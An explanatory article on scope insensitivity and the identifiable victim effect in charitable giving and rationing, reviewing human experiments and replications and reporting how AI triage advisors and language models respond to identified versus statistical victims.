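# How AI triage and allocation advisors should handle scope insensitivity and identifiable victims

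## Two biases, and what an allocation advisor does

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for the value people place on help to rise much more slowly than the number of people it reaches. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a particular person in need than to people in equal need who appear only as a number or a risk. Psychologists have studied both mainly in charitable giving and in judgments about public programmes, and they still dispute how strong the identifiable victim effect is. Both matter for rationing, such as deciding who gets an organ, a hospital bed or a flat. An allocation advisor is an AI system that ranks people or divides a budget when there is not enough for everyone, and gives its advice to a human or an institution.

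Oregon made a choice of this kind in July 1987, when it stopped paying for bone marrow, heart, liver and pancreas transplants through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Paying for the 34 or so transplants expected that year would have cost about $2.2 million. The Los Angeles Times reported in *A Transplant for Coby* (1987) that the state had moved this money into four programmes that served far more people, one of which was to give 1,500 women prenatal care. That autumn Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, needed a bone marrow transplant, and his mother had three weeks to find $100,000. Neighbours, schools and strangers raised $70,000, but he died on 2 December. His leukaemia had returned, so doctors could not have done the transplant even with the full sum.

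If the agency had asked an AI advisor whether to pay for his transplant, the advisor would have needed his odds of survival. His mother understood them to be 50%, but a doctor at the transplant hospital put them nearer 20%, which works out at $500,000 for each child who survives. The advisor would also have needed the cost per death prevented by prenatal care, which the newspaper account doesn't give. It gives only the number of women served, 1,500, and nobody said how many deaths the programme would prevent. What should the advisor say when one option would help an identifiable child and the other is described only by a number, which may not even measure the right thing?

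### Identified and statistical victims

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the underlying distinction between an individual life and a statistical life in 1968. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with his example. When a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, many people mail small donations. But hardly anyone responds to a report that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die.

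An identified victim is a particular person the decision maker already knows is in need, even without a name, picture or story. A statistical victim is someone who will suffer harm or get help, but whom the decision maker knows only as part of a number or a risk.

Identifying a victim can increase giving even when it reveals nothing personal. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, gave students $10 each and had half of each group lose it by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could share it with one of those who had lost theirs. Some givers drew the recipient's number just before deciding how much to give, others just after, and none learned anything else about the recipient. The first group gave $3.42 on average and the second $2.12. If a number is enough, everybody on a waiting list is an identified victim, however little their file says about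 them.

Outside the laboratory, identified victims differ from statistical victims in other ways, and Jenni and Loewenstein list four. Identified victims are more vivid. The harm to them is usually certain, while statistical harm is only probable. They make up the whole group at risk instead of a small fraction of it. The decision to help them comes after the accident or diagnosis, when blame is easier to assign. Some of these differences are easier to defend than others as reasons for preferring identified victims. Few people would endorse helping whoever had the most press coverage, while Jenni and Loewenstein consider a preference for averting certain deaths a grey area.

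### One formula for both biases

A single formula can hold both tendencies. The value that somebody puts on helping N people is

value = k × N^α

The scope exponent, α, sets how fast value grows with the number of people helped. Helping 100 people is worth 100 times as much as helping one at α = 1, 10 times as much at α = 0.5 (because 100^0.5 = 10), and the same at α = 0. The identification premium, k, is how many times more an identified victim counts than a statistical one. Small and Loewenstein's averages give k = 3.42 / 2.12, or about 1.6, and k = 1 would mean both count equally.

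The exponent comes from research on the senses. In some experiments, perceived brightness grows with an exponent of 0.5, so a light four times as strong looks only twice as bright. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) compares this with an experiment in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls, with an exponent of 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times the deaths seems about twice as large. (The paper's figure is three times, which would need an exponent of 0.5.) The exponent is not a fixed trait of the person, since it rose to 0.99 when the experimenters gave the same casualties as deaths per day.

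The effects of the two parameters also compound. One identified victim outweighs a group of statistical victims in equal need as long as the group is smaller than k^(1/α). With k = 1.6 and α = 1, the break-even is 1.6 people, so two statistical victims outweigh one identified victim. If α falls to 0.32, it takes more than four. Someone who valued lives in proportion to their number would have to give an identified victim 1,500 times the weight of a statistical one to choose him over 1,500 statistical victims. At α = 0.32, a little over 10 times the weight is enough.

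Psychophysical numbing, a close relative of scope insensitivity, is the tendency to value saving the same number of lives less when more lives are at risk in total. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues compare cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 with cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000. Each cut saves 1,000 people, but if the felt size of a loss grows with the square root of the number of deaths, the first reduces the felt loss by about 13 units and the second by only 1.6. The formula has no term for the total at risk, so an advisor could show α = 1 in a test that varied only the number saved and still show psychophysical numbing.

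The value of k can also change as N grows. The singularity effect is the claim that identification raises help for one victim but not for a group. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked Israeli students what they would give towards a drug that would save either one sick child or eight, at the same total cost. Adding an age, a name and a picture raised the average gift for one child from 47 shekels to 84. For eight children, the average was 44 without those details and 43 with them. So k was about 1.8 for the single child and about 1 for the group. Gifts to unidentified children were nearly the same for one as for eight, so α was roughly zero. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, describes cases in which concern falls as the number of victims rises, which psychologists call compassion fade. In those cases α would be negative.

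Experimenters mostly report Cohen's d instead of either parameter. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the answers; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In Small and Loewenstein's experiment, the difference was $1.30 and the spread about $2.19, so d was about 0.6. If the gifts had varied twice as widely around the same averages, k would still have been 1.6, but d would have been only 0.3. Conversely, an AI model that gives almost the same answer on every run can show a large d for a difference of a few cents.

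### From case record to decision

The simplest advisors apply a fixed scoring rule. Newer ones may use a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Instruction tuning trains the model further, on example answers and often on people's ratings, to follow requests. In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, either because the user asks for them or because its developers trained it to.

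Every method starts with case records. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) describes how staff in Los Angeles, at shelters and on the street, gave homeless people a questionnaire, turned the answers into a vulnerability score from 0 to 17, and stored it in a database with details such as age group and location. A story can enter the records through any open part of the form, such as a photograph or a free-text field that holds a page about one household and a line about the next. The number of people a programme would help may be missing from the records. For example, a programme that prevents evictions has no files on the families it would keep housed, because none of them has applied yet.

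The format of the input can also affect how much a model responds to the numbers. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on dilemmas in which the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed ran from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemma was presented as text, one large open model's probability of choosing to act rose from 0.1 at the worst ratio to 0.6 at the best. When it was presented as an image, the models were often about as likely to act at one ratio as at another.

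The advisor then compares the cases. A score formula adds up points, so a story affects the result only if someone has converted it into points, and household size counts only if the designers gave it a field. Decision models assign a probability to each of a few fixed triage categories. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026), the best of them placed 72.1% of synthetic cases correctly. A general language model can take in the whole file, including emotional details.

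Language models are fragile when they have to rank many cases at once. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) therefore had three models compare cases two at a time, for homeless services and for emergency patients, and combined the results into a ranking. (A list of 100 households makes 4,950 pairs.) A model may put A before B, B before C and C before A. Pokharel and colleagues score the rarity of such cycles from 0 to 1, and separately measure how much the ranking changes from run to run. The Llama model did best on the first measure and Qwen on the second. They warn that neither measure can detect a perfectly consistent bias, so a model that always put the more touching file first could score perfectly on both.

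Some evidence suggests that emotional details in a patient's file can affect an AI advisor's recommendations. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that models often change their judgments of life-and-death cases when given emotional details that don't change human judgments. Details in a file can also count against the patient. In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Alexander (2026) describes tests on emergency records in which one stigmatising label moved some high-risk patients down the order.

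An allocation advisor produces a ranking or a division of money. A ranking includes only the people on its list, so it leaves out statistical victims entirely. A budget table can mislead through its units. In scenarios by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, a water-purification plane would raise the share of need met from 5% to 50% in a small refugee camp, or from 5% to 7% in a large one. It would keep about 1,500 people alive in either camp, and an advisor that showed only the percentages would hide this.

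Finally, a person accepts or overrides the advice. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises a hospital study in which nurses using an AI tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. Evidence of such benefits is still limited. Ashour (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and concluded that the models separate high-risk from low-risk adults well, but that this does not establish better outcomes for patients.

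Unlike the tool, the nurse also has the patient in front of her, so her override can correct for what the record missed. But it can just as well undo something the advisor handled properly, by bringing a story back into the decision or leaving out a number. Connie Easter, an official in Oregon's welfare division, kept a photograph of Coby Howard in her office and looked at it every day as a reminder of what such decisions meant.

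### Ranking, budgeting and giving

How much each bias matters depends on the advisor's task. When an advisor ranks people for one resource, such as a kidney or a subsidised flat, every candidate is an identified victim and most count as one person. The scope-insensitivity exponent therefore has little effect, except in cases such as a family of six competing with a single adult. The identifiable-victim premium can still distort the order if it varies between candidates because some files are more vivid than others.

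Both biases can affect how a budget is divided between programmes. N may range from a handful to many thousands, and some beneficiaries are identified people while others have not yet become cases. Oregon's decision was of this type. People also most often invoke the rule of rescue in this setting. The rule is the felt duty to save an identified person in immediate danger, even where the money would save more people elsewhere.

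Advising an individual on a gift is also different, because the money belongs to the giver and appeals tend to arrive one at a time. Psychologists call judging each case alone separate evaluation, and judging cases side by side joint evaluation. Ranking cases always involves joint evaluation. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten studies, with 9,187 participants, of how such effects change between the two modes and when people must choose. Researchers also find gift advice the easiest job to test. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) had 16 language models read an appeal and allot between $0 and $5. Applying results from a $5 gift to a transplant list requires an extra inference that is often shaky.

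### Reproduce, correct, flag

An advisor's designers can adopt one of three policies towards these biases. One is to reproduce them, which means giving the answer that people would give. Suppose the public has k = 3 and α = 0.5, and the choice is between one named patient and four unnamed patients in equal need. The named patient scores 3 and the four together score 4^0.5 = 2, so an advisor that reproduces the biases recommends the named patient.

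An advisor that corrects for a bias gives the answer it would reach without it. With k and α both set to 1, the scores are 1 for the named patient and 4 for the other four, so the advice changes to treating the four. But someone must first decide what counts as bias. Suppose the named patient will certainly die without treatment, while each of the other four has a one-in-ten risk of dying. Treatment that works would save one life if given to him and 0.4 lives on average if given to them, so choosing him requires no premium for being named.

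An advisor that flags a bias shows the official where it may be acting and leaves the choice to them. It would tell the official that the order reverses when options are weighted in proportion to the number of people affected, or when the name and photograph are removed from the file, and it would make no recommendation of its own.

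## How people respond to numbers of victims and to single victims

One of the starkest cases of scope insensitivity comes from a survey in the early 1990s. The economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what their households would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The largest number of birds was 100 times the smallest, but the average payment was only 10% higher, so the scope exponent is log(88/80) / log(100), or about 0.02. At that value, doubling the number of birds raises the amount people would pay by 1.4%.

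The main reply, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues made in the 1990s, is that these answers express an attitude towards the problem rather than a price, and that the attitude is much the same whatever the number of birds. Hardly anyone has worked out what a bird is worth to them, and a survey that asks for dollars gives them only one way to show that they dislike the idea of birds dying in oil. Household budgets also limit how much the answers can rise, because someone who offers $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000 at the same rate.

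The reply convincingly explains what people had in mind. But their answers are still a poor guide to policy, because an agency that took them at face value would treat a programme for 200,000 birds as barely better than one for 2,000.

### Spending other people's money on human lives

The budget explanation doesn't fit experiments in which people spend an institution's money. In one, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students to imagine chairing a medical charity. Three institutions each wanted $10 million for a new treatment, each for a different disease. The diseases had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people the year before. The students wrote the minimum number of lives each treatment would have to save to merit the money.

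The price was $10 million each time, so the students had no obvious reason to change the minimum number of lives a treatment had to save. But 65% of them raised it as the death toll rose, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000 lives for the three diseases. At those medians, the charity would turn down a treatment that saved 90,000 people from the most common disease but pay the same sum for one that saved 9,000 from the rarest. Another 28% of the students set a single minimum for all three diseases, and their median was only 100 lives. The wide gap between the two groups' medians suggests that few of the students had a price for a life in mind.

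Psychophysical numbing also changed yes-or-no decisions. In the refugee-camp scenarios described earlier, students rated the benefit of sending the water-purification plane at 6.5 out of 8 for the small camp and 4.5 for the large one. They would send the plane to the small camp 93% of the time and to the large camp 59% of the time. The researchers left out everyone who believed the plane would save substantially more people in the small camp, so that misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

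In an earlier, less direct test by the same team, 54 students each weighed a refugee programme against a domestic programme for jobs or roads, on a scale from −6 to +6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The refugee programme would save 4,500 lives whether the camp held 11,000 people or 250,000. The average rating was 0.45 for the smaller camp and −0.20 for the larger one. When asked directly, 44% of the students said it was better to save the lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% preferred the larger camp.

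Only one of these two camp experiments has replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment, in which people rated one camp at a time, gave the original result in both attempts. The experiment with the domestic programmes gave the opposite result in all three attempts: people preferred to save 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including how people compare the options and the priority they give to their own country.

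Psychophysical numbing depends on how the options are presented. It is strong when people look at one programme at a time and see what share of the need it would meet, but a different layout can remove or even reverse it. Among the students who had played the role of the charity's chair, more than 60% ranked the treatment that saved the most lives first once they saw all three results side by side.

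### From one child to two

The studies so far mostly compare one number of victims in the thousands with a larger one. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) proposed that concern may begin to fall with the second person. They showed 208 Swedish students a picture and a short story of a seven-year-old girl, Rokia, a nine-year-old boy, Moussa, or both children, and asked how much of 70 kronor they would give. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the two together. The exponent relating donations to the number of children is therefore about −0.5.

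The drop was much smaller with real money. Another 168 students, who had just earned 70 kronor for a survey, gave 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two, an exponent of about −0.2. That difference was significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. In a third experiment, 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight children in turn. They gave 24.9 kronor for one child and 23.4 for two, an exponent of about −0.1.

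The evidence that people give less to two children than to one is therefore rather weak. There is firmer evidence that they don't give more. In the second experiment, proportional giving would have meant 49 kronor for two children. The students could afford this out of their 70 kronor, but they gave less than half that amount.

Västfjäll and colleagues also reversed the decline by describing several children as a single unit. This matters for housing and benefits, where six people may arrive as one family with one file. A caseworker might stay more concerned about that family than about six unrelated people, though the experiment did not test caseworkers.

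### What identification adds

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) describes famous cases in which the public sent over $700,000 for Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas, £275,000 for Ali Abbas, a boy wounded in the Iraq war, and more than $48,000 to save a dog adrift on a ship near Hawaii. These cases are weak evidence of how people treat an ordinary identified victim. They became famous because they attracted money, and nobody keeps a list of the identified children whose appeals failed, so looking only at famous cases makes the identifiable victim effect look enormous. Experiments deal with this problem by assigning people to appeals at random.

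In the best-known experiment on identifiable victims, Small and colleagues paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for a short survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version had a picture of a girl named Rokia and said that any money would go to her and change her life for the better. The other described food shortages in four African countries, with figures such as 11 million Ethiopians in need of immediate food assistance. People gave an average of $2.83 after the first letter and $1.17 after the second. In a later experiment with the same letters, the averages were $2.38 and $1.14.

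The ratio of 2.4 in the first experiment reflects both the identification premium, k, and the number of people who need help, N, which also differs between the letters. The ratio equals k divided by N^α. The statistical letter mentions some 21 million people, so k is 2.4 if α is 0, but about 3.4 if α is 0.02, as for the birds. The letters also differ in country, in whether there is a picture, and in whether the donor's money reaches someone in particular.

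Jenni and Loewenstein had already tried to test the differences between identified and statistical victims separately. They wrote pairs of scenarios that varied only one difference at a time, and 86 people rated how important it was to act in each scenario.

- Vividness made no detectable difference. Eight people gave a higher rating to rescuing a young secretary on her way to see her parents than to rescuing an anonymous crash victim, 13 did the opposite, and 64 rated the two the same.
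- Certainty helped. Ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt outranked ten expected deaths for 26 people, and the reverse held for six.
- Acting after the harmful event did not help. Only 12 people put finding someone already exposed to a pesticide above warning someone about to be exposed, and 24 put the warning first.
- The share of those at risk had the clearest effect. For 44 people, a scheme that would save all 25 who die each year at one road interchange outranked one that would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on all American roads. Thirteen rated them the other way round.

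A second study tested vividness again, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport. They read a realistic news story about a man or woman trapped in a collapsed garage after an earthquake. Some versions included the victim's family, occupation and photograph. These details made no reliable difference to how much people cared, and those who saw the photograph reported caring least. The share at risk again affected how much people cared, though this time the result fell just short of the 5% threshold for statistical significance.

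Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that identified victims get more help mainly because each one makes up a whole reference group. Jessica McClure was the only person at risk, so rescuing her would save 100% of the group. If they are right, the identifiable victim effect is largely an extreme case of psychophysical numbing. An official could then remove the effect by changing the denominator, because the same patient is one of one in her own file and one of 400 in the register for her disease. But Jenni and Loewenstein admit that people may have thought the interchange scheme was more effective or more believable than the national one, which weakens their evidence.

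Small and Loewenstein doubted that the reference group fully explained the identifiable victim effect, so they designed their experiments to hold it constant. In the laboratory, as described earlier, people gave more when they drew a recipient's number before deciding. The next experiment took place at shopping centres and the airport in Pittsburgh, where 234 people received $5 for completing a survey, along with a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The letter described four needy families without naming them. One version said the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and the other said it was about to choose. Neither version told people which family it was. The average gift was $2.93 when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not, and the share of people who gave anything was 69.5% and 56.9% respectively. Both letters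 described four families, so a reference-group effect cannot explain the difference.

Kogut and Ritov varied how much donors knew about the victims. In their first experiment, with 247 students, a full description raised gifts for one sick child but not for a group of eight. Gifts to the single child averaged 47 shekels when the child was unidentified, 26 when donors knew only the child's age, 73 when they also knew the name, and 84 when they also saw a picture. Only the last average differed reliably from the first. A second, smaller experiment found the same pattern. In a third, 78 students could donate part or all of the ten shekels they had just earned, or add money of their own. They gave an average of 6.4 shekels to one identified child and 3.2 to an identified group of eight.

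### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

A 2016 meta-analysis, which pooled 41 results from 22 experiments, found a far weaker effect. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.1, which is half of what researchers usually call small. The effect looked reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when people were asked for money and shown a photograph of a single poor child who bore little blame for the situation. The three largest experiments found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

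Small studies with striking results are easier to publish than small studies with dull ones, which inflates an average like this. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results and allowed for missing studies, the estimated correlation fell to 0.002. They found the data about 15 times more probable if the effect did not exist than if it did. Their method averages over several statistical models, some of which assume that the effect is exactly zero. If such models got half the weight and the others estimated a correlation of 0.10, the average would be 0.05, a value that neither kind of model supports. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues on these grounds that an estimate near zero is not by itself evidence of no effect. This objection weakens the support for the 0.002 estimate, but it does not affect the evidence from the very large experiments.

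Maier and colleagues also ran a new version of the Rokia experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists it as a failed replication. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in the answers, to three decimal places, and the upper end of the plausible range was 0.3%.

A close replication of Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, published in 2024, also failed to reproduce the original result. Of the 2,003 Americans who completed the online questionnaire, the researchers kept 1,835 under rules they had set in advance. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and pictures, and chose how much of an imaginary $5 to give. They gave about $3 on average in every condition. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number reliably affected donations, and identification had no greater effect for one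 child than for eight.

The table shows this result alongside the earlier ones. The ratio is the average gift to identified victims divided by the average gift to the others, and d is calculated from the averages and spreads in each study.

| Experiment | Participants in all | Ratio | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, number drawn before or after | 76 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Small and Loewenstein, house for a family | 234 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
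| Small and colleagues, Rokia or statistics | 121 | 2.4 | about 0.9 |
| Kogut and Ritov, first experiment, one child | 247 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Kogut and Ritov, second experiment, one child | 112 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Repetition of Kogut and Ritov's second experiment | 1,835 | about 1 | below 0.1 |

The early experiments had too few people to reliably detect an effect of the size the meta-analysis suggests. With 38 people in each group, as in the laboratory game, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.64 or more. To have the same chance of detecting a d of 0.1, it would need nearly 1,600 people in each group. The 2024 replication had roughly 460 in each of the two relevant groups, enough to detect a d of about 0.2. It is therefore strong evidence against the effect Kogut and Ritov reported, but only weak evidence against a very small one.

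The replication had other weaknesses. Over a third of the people in one condition gave the full $5, so the limit may have hidden differences among the most generous. The limit also restricted how much sensitivity to numbers the study could find. If people give $3 for one child and can give no more than $5 for eight, the exponent cannot exceed 0.25. The researchers point out that equal gifts for one child and for eight are odd because they violate proportionality. The null result is therefore evidence against the singularity effect and, allowing for the $5 limit, good evidence of scope insensitivity.

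The evidence for scope insensitivity is much stronger than the evidence for the identifiable victim effect. In almost every study here, including those that failed to replicate another effect, people's valuations rise far less than in proportion to numbers. A general identification premium of 1.5 or 2 is no longer credible. The best guess for an average case is a premium close to 1, though it may be larger when a donor sees one appealing child. However, the two failed replications used pictures and stories, and neither repeated the experiments in which the victim was merely chosen in advance. The evidence that choosing a victim in advance has an effect by itself comes from two modest studies, the larger of which only just reached the 5% significance threshold.

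In the 2024 data, some of the identified children were described as American and had American names, while others were described as Russian and had Russian names. The Russian children received less than the American ones (d = 0.24) and less than children about whom people knew nothing. Identifying a child did not increase what the child received on average, but details that marked the child as an outsider could reduce it. For an official reading case files, the risk of giving outsiders less may matter more than the risk of favoring identified people.

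### Feelings, groups and shares

Psychologists usually explain both biases by emotion. A particular child quickly produces a feeling that moves people to give, and large numbers produce no matching feeling. Some evidence supports this explanation. Small and colleagues found that people who said they were more moved gave more to Rokia (a correlation of 0.55), and that the correlation was weaker in the other conditions (0.33 to 0.39). In another of their experiments, people who first did arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who first wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". Neither exercise changed gifts to statistical victims.

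Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that people give more to a single victim because they feel more strongly. People who read about Rokia didn't report reliably stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Researchers also disagree about which feeling leads people to give. Kogut and Ritov found that a single identified child caused more distress, and that distress, unlike sympathy, was associated with larger gifts. Västfjäll and colleagues point to pleasant feelings instead. Their students felt better about giving to one child than to two, and the muscles used in smiling were more active when they looked at one child. But the students with real money rated their feelings after deciding how much to give, so giving generously may have made them feel good, in which case the feeling doesn't explain the gift.

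Another explanation is that people expect a single person to be coherent, so they take in more information about that person and form a firmer impression than they would of a group. Kogut and Ritov predicted from this that details would increase giving to one child but not to eight. The explanation would also show why giving recovered when Västfjäll and colleagues presented several children as a unit. However, Kogut and Ritov's prediction failed in the large replication, which leaves fewer findings for the theory to explain.

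*Scope insensitivity* (Dickert, 2015) describes two processes that are easy to confuse. In compassion collapse, sympathy breaks down quickly when there are many victims. In psychophysical numbing, each additional life still counts, but less than the one before, as in the judgments of war deaths. The drop from one child to two is the clearest candidate for compassion collapse, but it shrank when the money was real.

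The two processes would call for different remedies. If sympathy shuts down, a larger number can hurt a programme's chances of funding, and an official might do better to describe one family. If people are numbed, so that each additional life adds less than the one before, a larger number still helps, but the official needs a way to give every life its full weight. The evidence favours numbing in most cases where an agency divides a budget.

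### Doctors and officials

Few of the people in these experiments ration anything as part of their job. Physicians are an exception, and in 1990 Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky compared their decisions about an individual patient with their decisions about a group. According to Kogut and Ritov's summary, physicians who considered an individual were more likely to order an additional test, spend time assessing the patient directly, recommend a risky therapy and avoid raising some troubling issues. Redelmeier and Tversky concluded that physicians give more weight to a patient's personal concerns when they think of one person, and more weight to general effectiveness when they think of a group.

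The study found that physicians can decide the same question differently when they consider patients individually than when they consider them as a group. This differs somewhat from the identifiable victim effect. The physicians were not choosing between one patient and several others, so the study provides no value for k. But their decisions were inconsistent. A policy for 100 similar patients is just 100 individual decisions, so a doctor who orders a test for each patient but would advise against it for the group must be wrong in one of the two cases. Attention to the individual also doesn't always serve the patient, since a doctor may avoid a painful subject that the patient needs to hear about.

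Blame may lead officials to favour identified victims even where sympathy does not. Jenni and Loewenstein asked visitors at Pittsburgh airport to imagine running a hospital with a tight budget. Some imagined refusing a child with lead poisoning an expensive experimental treatment that had a 0.1% chance of success. Others imagined refusing to pay for lead tests for all local children, when there was a 0.1% chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal dose. In both stories a child then died. People felt about 0.8 points more responsible, on a seven-point scale, when they had refused the child treatment.

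But the experimental treatment would almost certainly have failed, so refusing it probably changed nothing, while testing every child might well have caught the other poisoning in time. If real administrators feel as these people did, they have a personal reason to pay for the treatment and skip the tests. However, the experiment measured how travellers expected to feel, and no hospital budget was at stake.

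The results of gift experiments apply only partly to professional rationing. A donor decides how much to give up, and can be generous to Rokia without taking anything from another child. An official with a fixed budget or a single kidney can give more to one person only by giving less to another. A larger gift to an identified victim is therefore evidence of stronger motivation to help, but only indirect evidence of how the donor would choose between two people in need.

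Professionals also see many cases, which probably reduces any extra weight they give to vivid ones. Kogut and Ritov suggest that judging several victims close together may be like judging a group, where identifying details made little difference. They offer this as a reason why participants in Jenni and Loewenstein's studies, including the airport visitors, ignored the vivid details, since all of them considered several victims. If the suggestion is right, a nurse with 30 patients waiting should be less swayed by one touching story than a donor who reads a single letter. A committee that meets to consider one child's appeal is in a situation more like the donor's.

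The victims in the experiments were also unusual. Kogut and Ritov used attractive two-year-olds from their participants' own society, and warned that other victims may not have the same effect. Many real claimants are adults whom an official may blame for their condition. The results on numbers transfer better because the tasks resemble public budgeting. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues had people allocate an institution's money among programmes of different sizes, much as a health agency does. However, their participants were students without training in the work, and an experienced budget officer may disregard the percentages.

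Time pressure may also bring out biases that have little to do with numbers or names. Small and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Linda Skitka and colleagues asked people who should get subsidised AIDS drugs. The patients differed in how they had caught the disease. When participants had to do a distracting task at the same time, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they considered blameworthy. Without the distraction, conservatives still did so, while liberals helped both kinds of patient equally.

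## How language models respond to the same cases

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including charity appeals, news stories about trapped children and the psychologists' papers. Models might therefore respond to victims much as people do. Raiyan tested this in March and April 2026 with 16 models, ten experiments and 51,955 trials. In a typical trial, a model read that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey, then read an appeal and chose a whole number of dollars to give.

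### One child or a page of statistics

The first experiment repeated the comparison between Rokia and the statistics on African food shortages, almost word for word. Raiyan added four more children and four rewordings of the statistics. On average, the models gave $4.06 to an identified child and $3.79 to statistical victims. The effect is small (d = 0.22). The identified child received 1.07 times as much as the statistical victims, compared with 2.4 times as much in the original experiment on people.

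The models differ widely from one another, which the average does not show. The last two columns of the table separate the trials by temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature 0, a model nearly always picks the most probable next word. "Tuned" and "base" mark versions of Llama 3 with and without instruction tuning.

| Model | Identified | Statistical | d | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
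|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | undefined |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | not given | 0.41 |
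| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −0.70 | 0.34 | not given |
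| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Kimi K2.5 favoured identified children most and GPT-5.2 favoured statistical victims most, but neither result is reliable. Kimi K2.5's result comes from only 35 trials, compared with 130 for most of the other models. The direction of GPT-5.2's bias changed with the temperature, a setting few officials have heard of, and so did GPT-OSS-120B's. A hospital that bought an advisor built on either GPT model could therefore get opposite biases at different temperatures.

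Some of the other rows are also easy to misread. The effect of −0.30 for Claude Opus 4.6 looks large only because its gifts hardly varied, and the actual difference was five cents. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the tuned Llama 3 8B gave the full $5 every time, so the $5 limit may be hiding a preference. The base version of Llama 3 8B often failed to answer in the required format, and Raiyan doesn't treat its result as meaningful.

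The number of trials makes the remaining results look more reliable than they are. Nearly all the averages are exact multiples of 20 cents. At temperature 0.7, each average covers dozens of whole-dollar gifts, which would normally produce figures such as $4.16 or $3.94. Multiples of 20 cents would happen if each appeal had only five versions and a model always gave the same answer to the same version. GPT-5.2's averages at temperature 0, $4.20 and $3.80, could come from five answers totaling $21 and five totaling $19.

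The pooled effect is also unreliable. Raiyan's breakdown of all 3,726 trials by temperature gives an effect of 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.10 at temperature 0.7. The average weighted by number of trials is about 0.13, which is close to the old meta-analytic figure of 0.1 for people, though Raiyan concludes that the effect in models is twice as large. The safest reading is that a few models clearly favour the identified child on this task, a few may lean the other way, and the average across models is close to zero.

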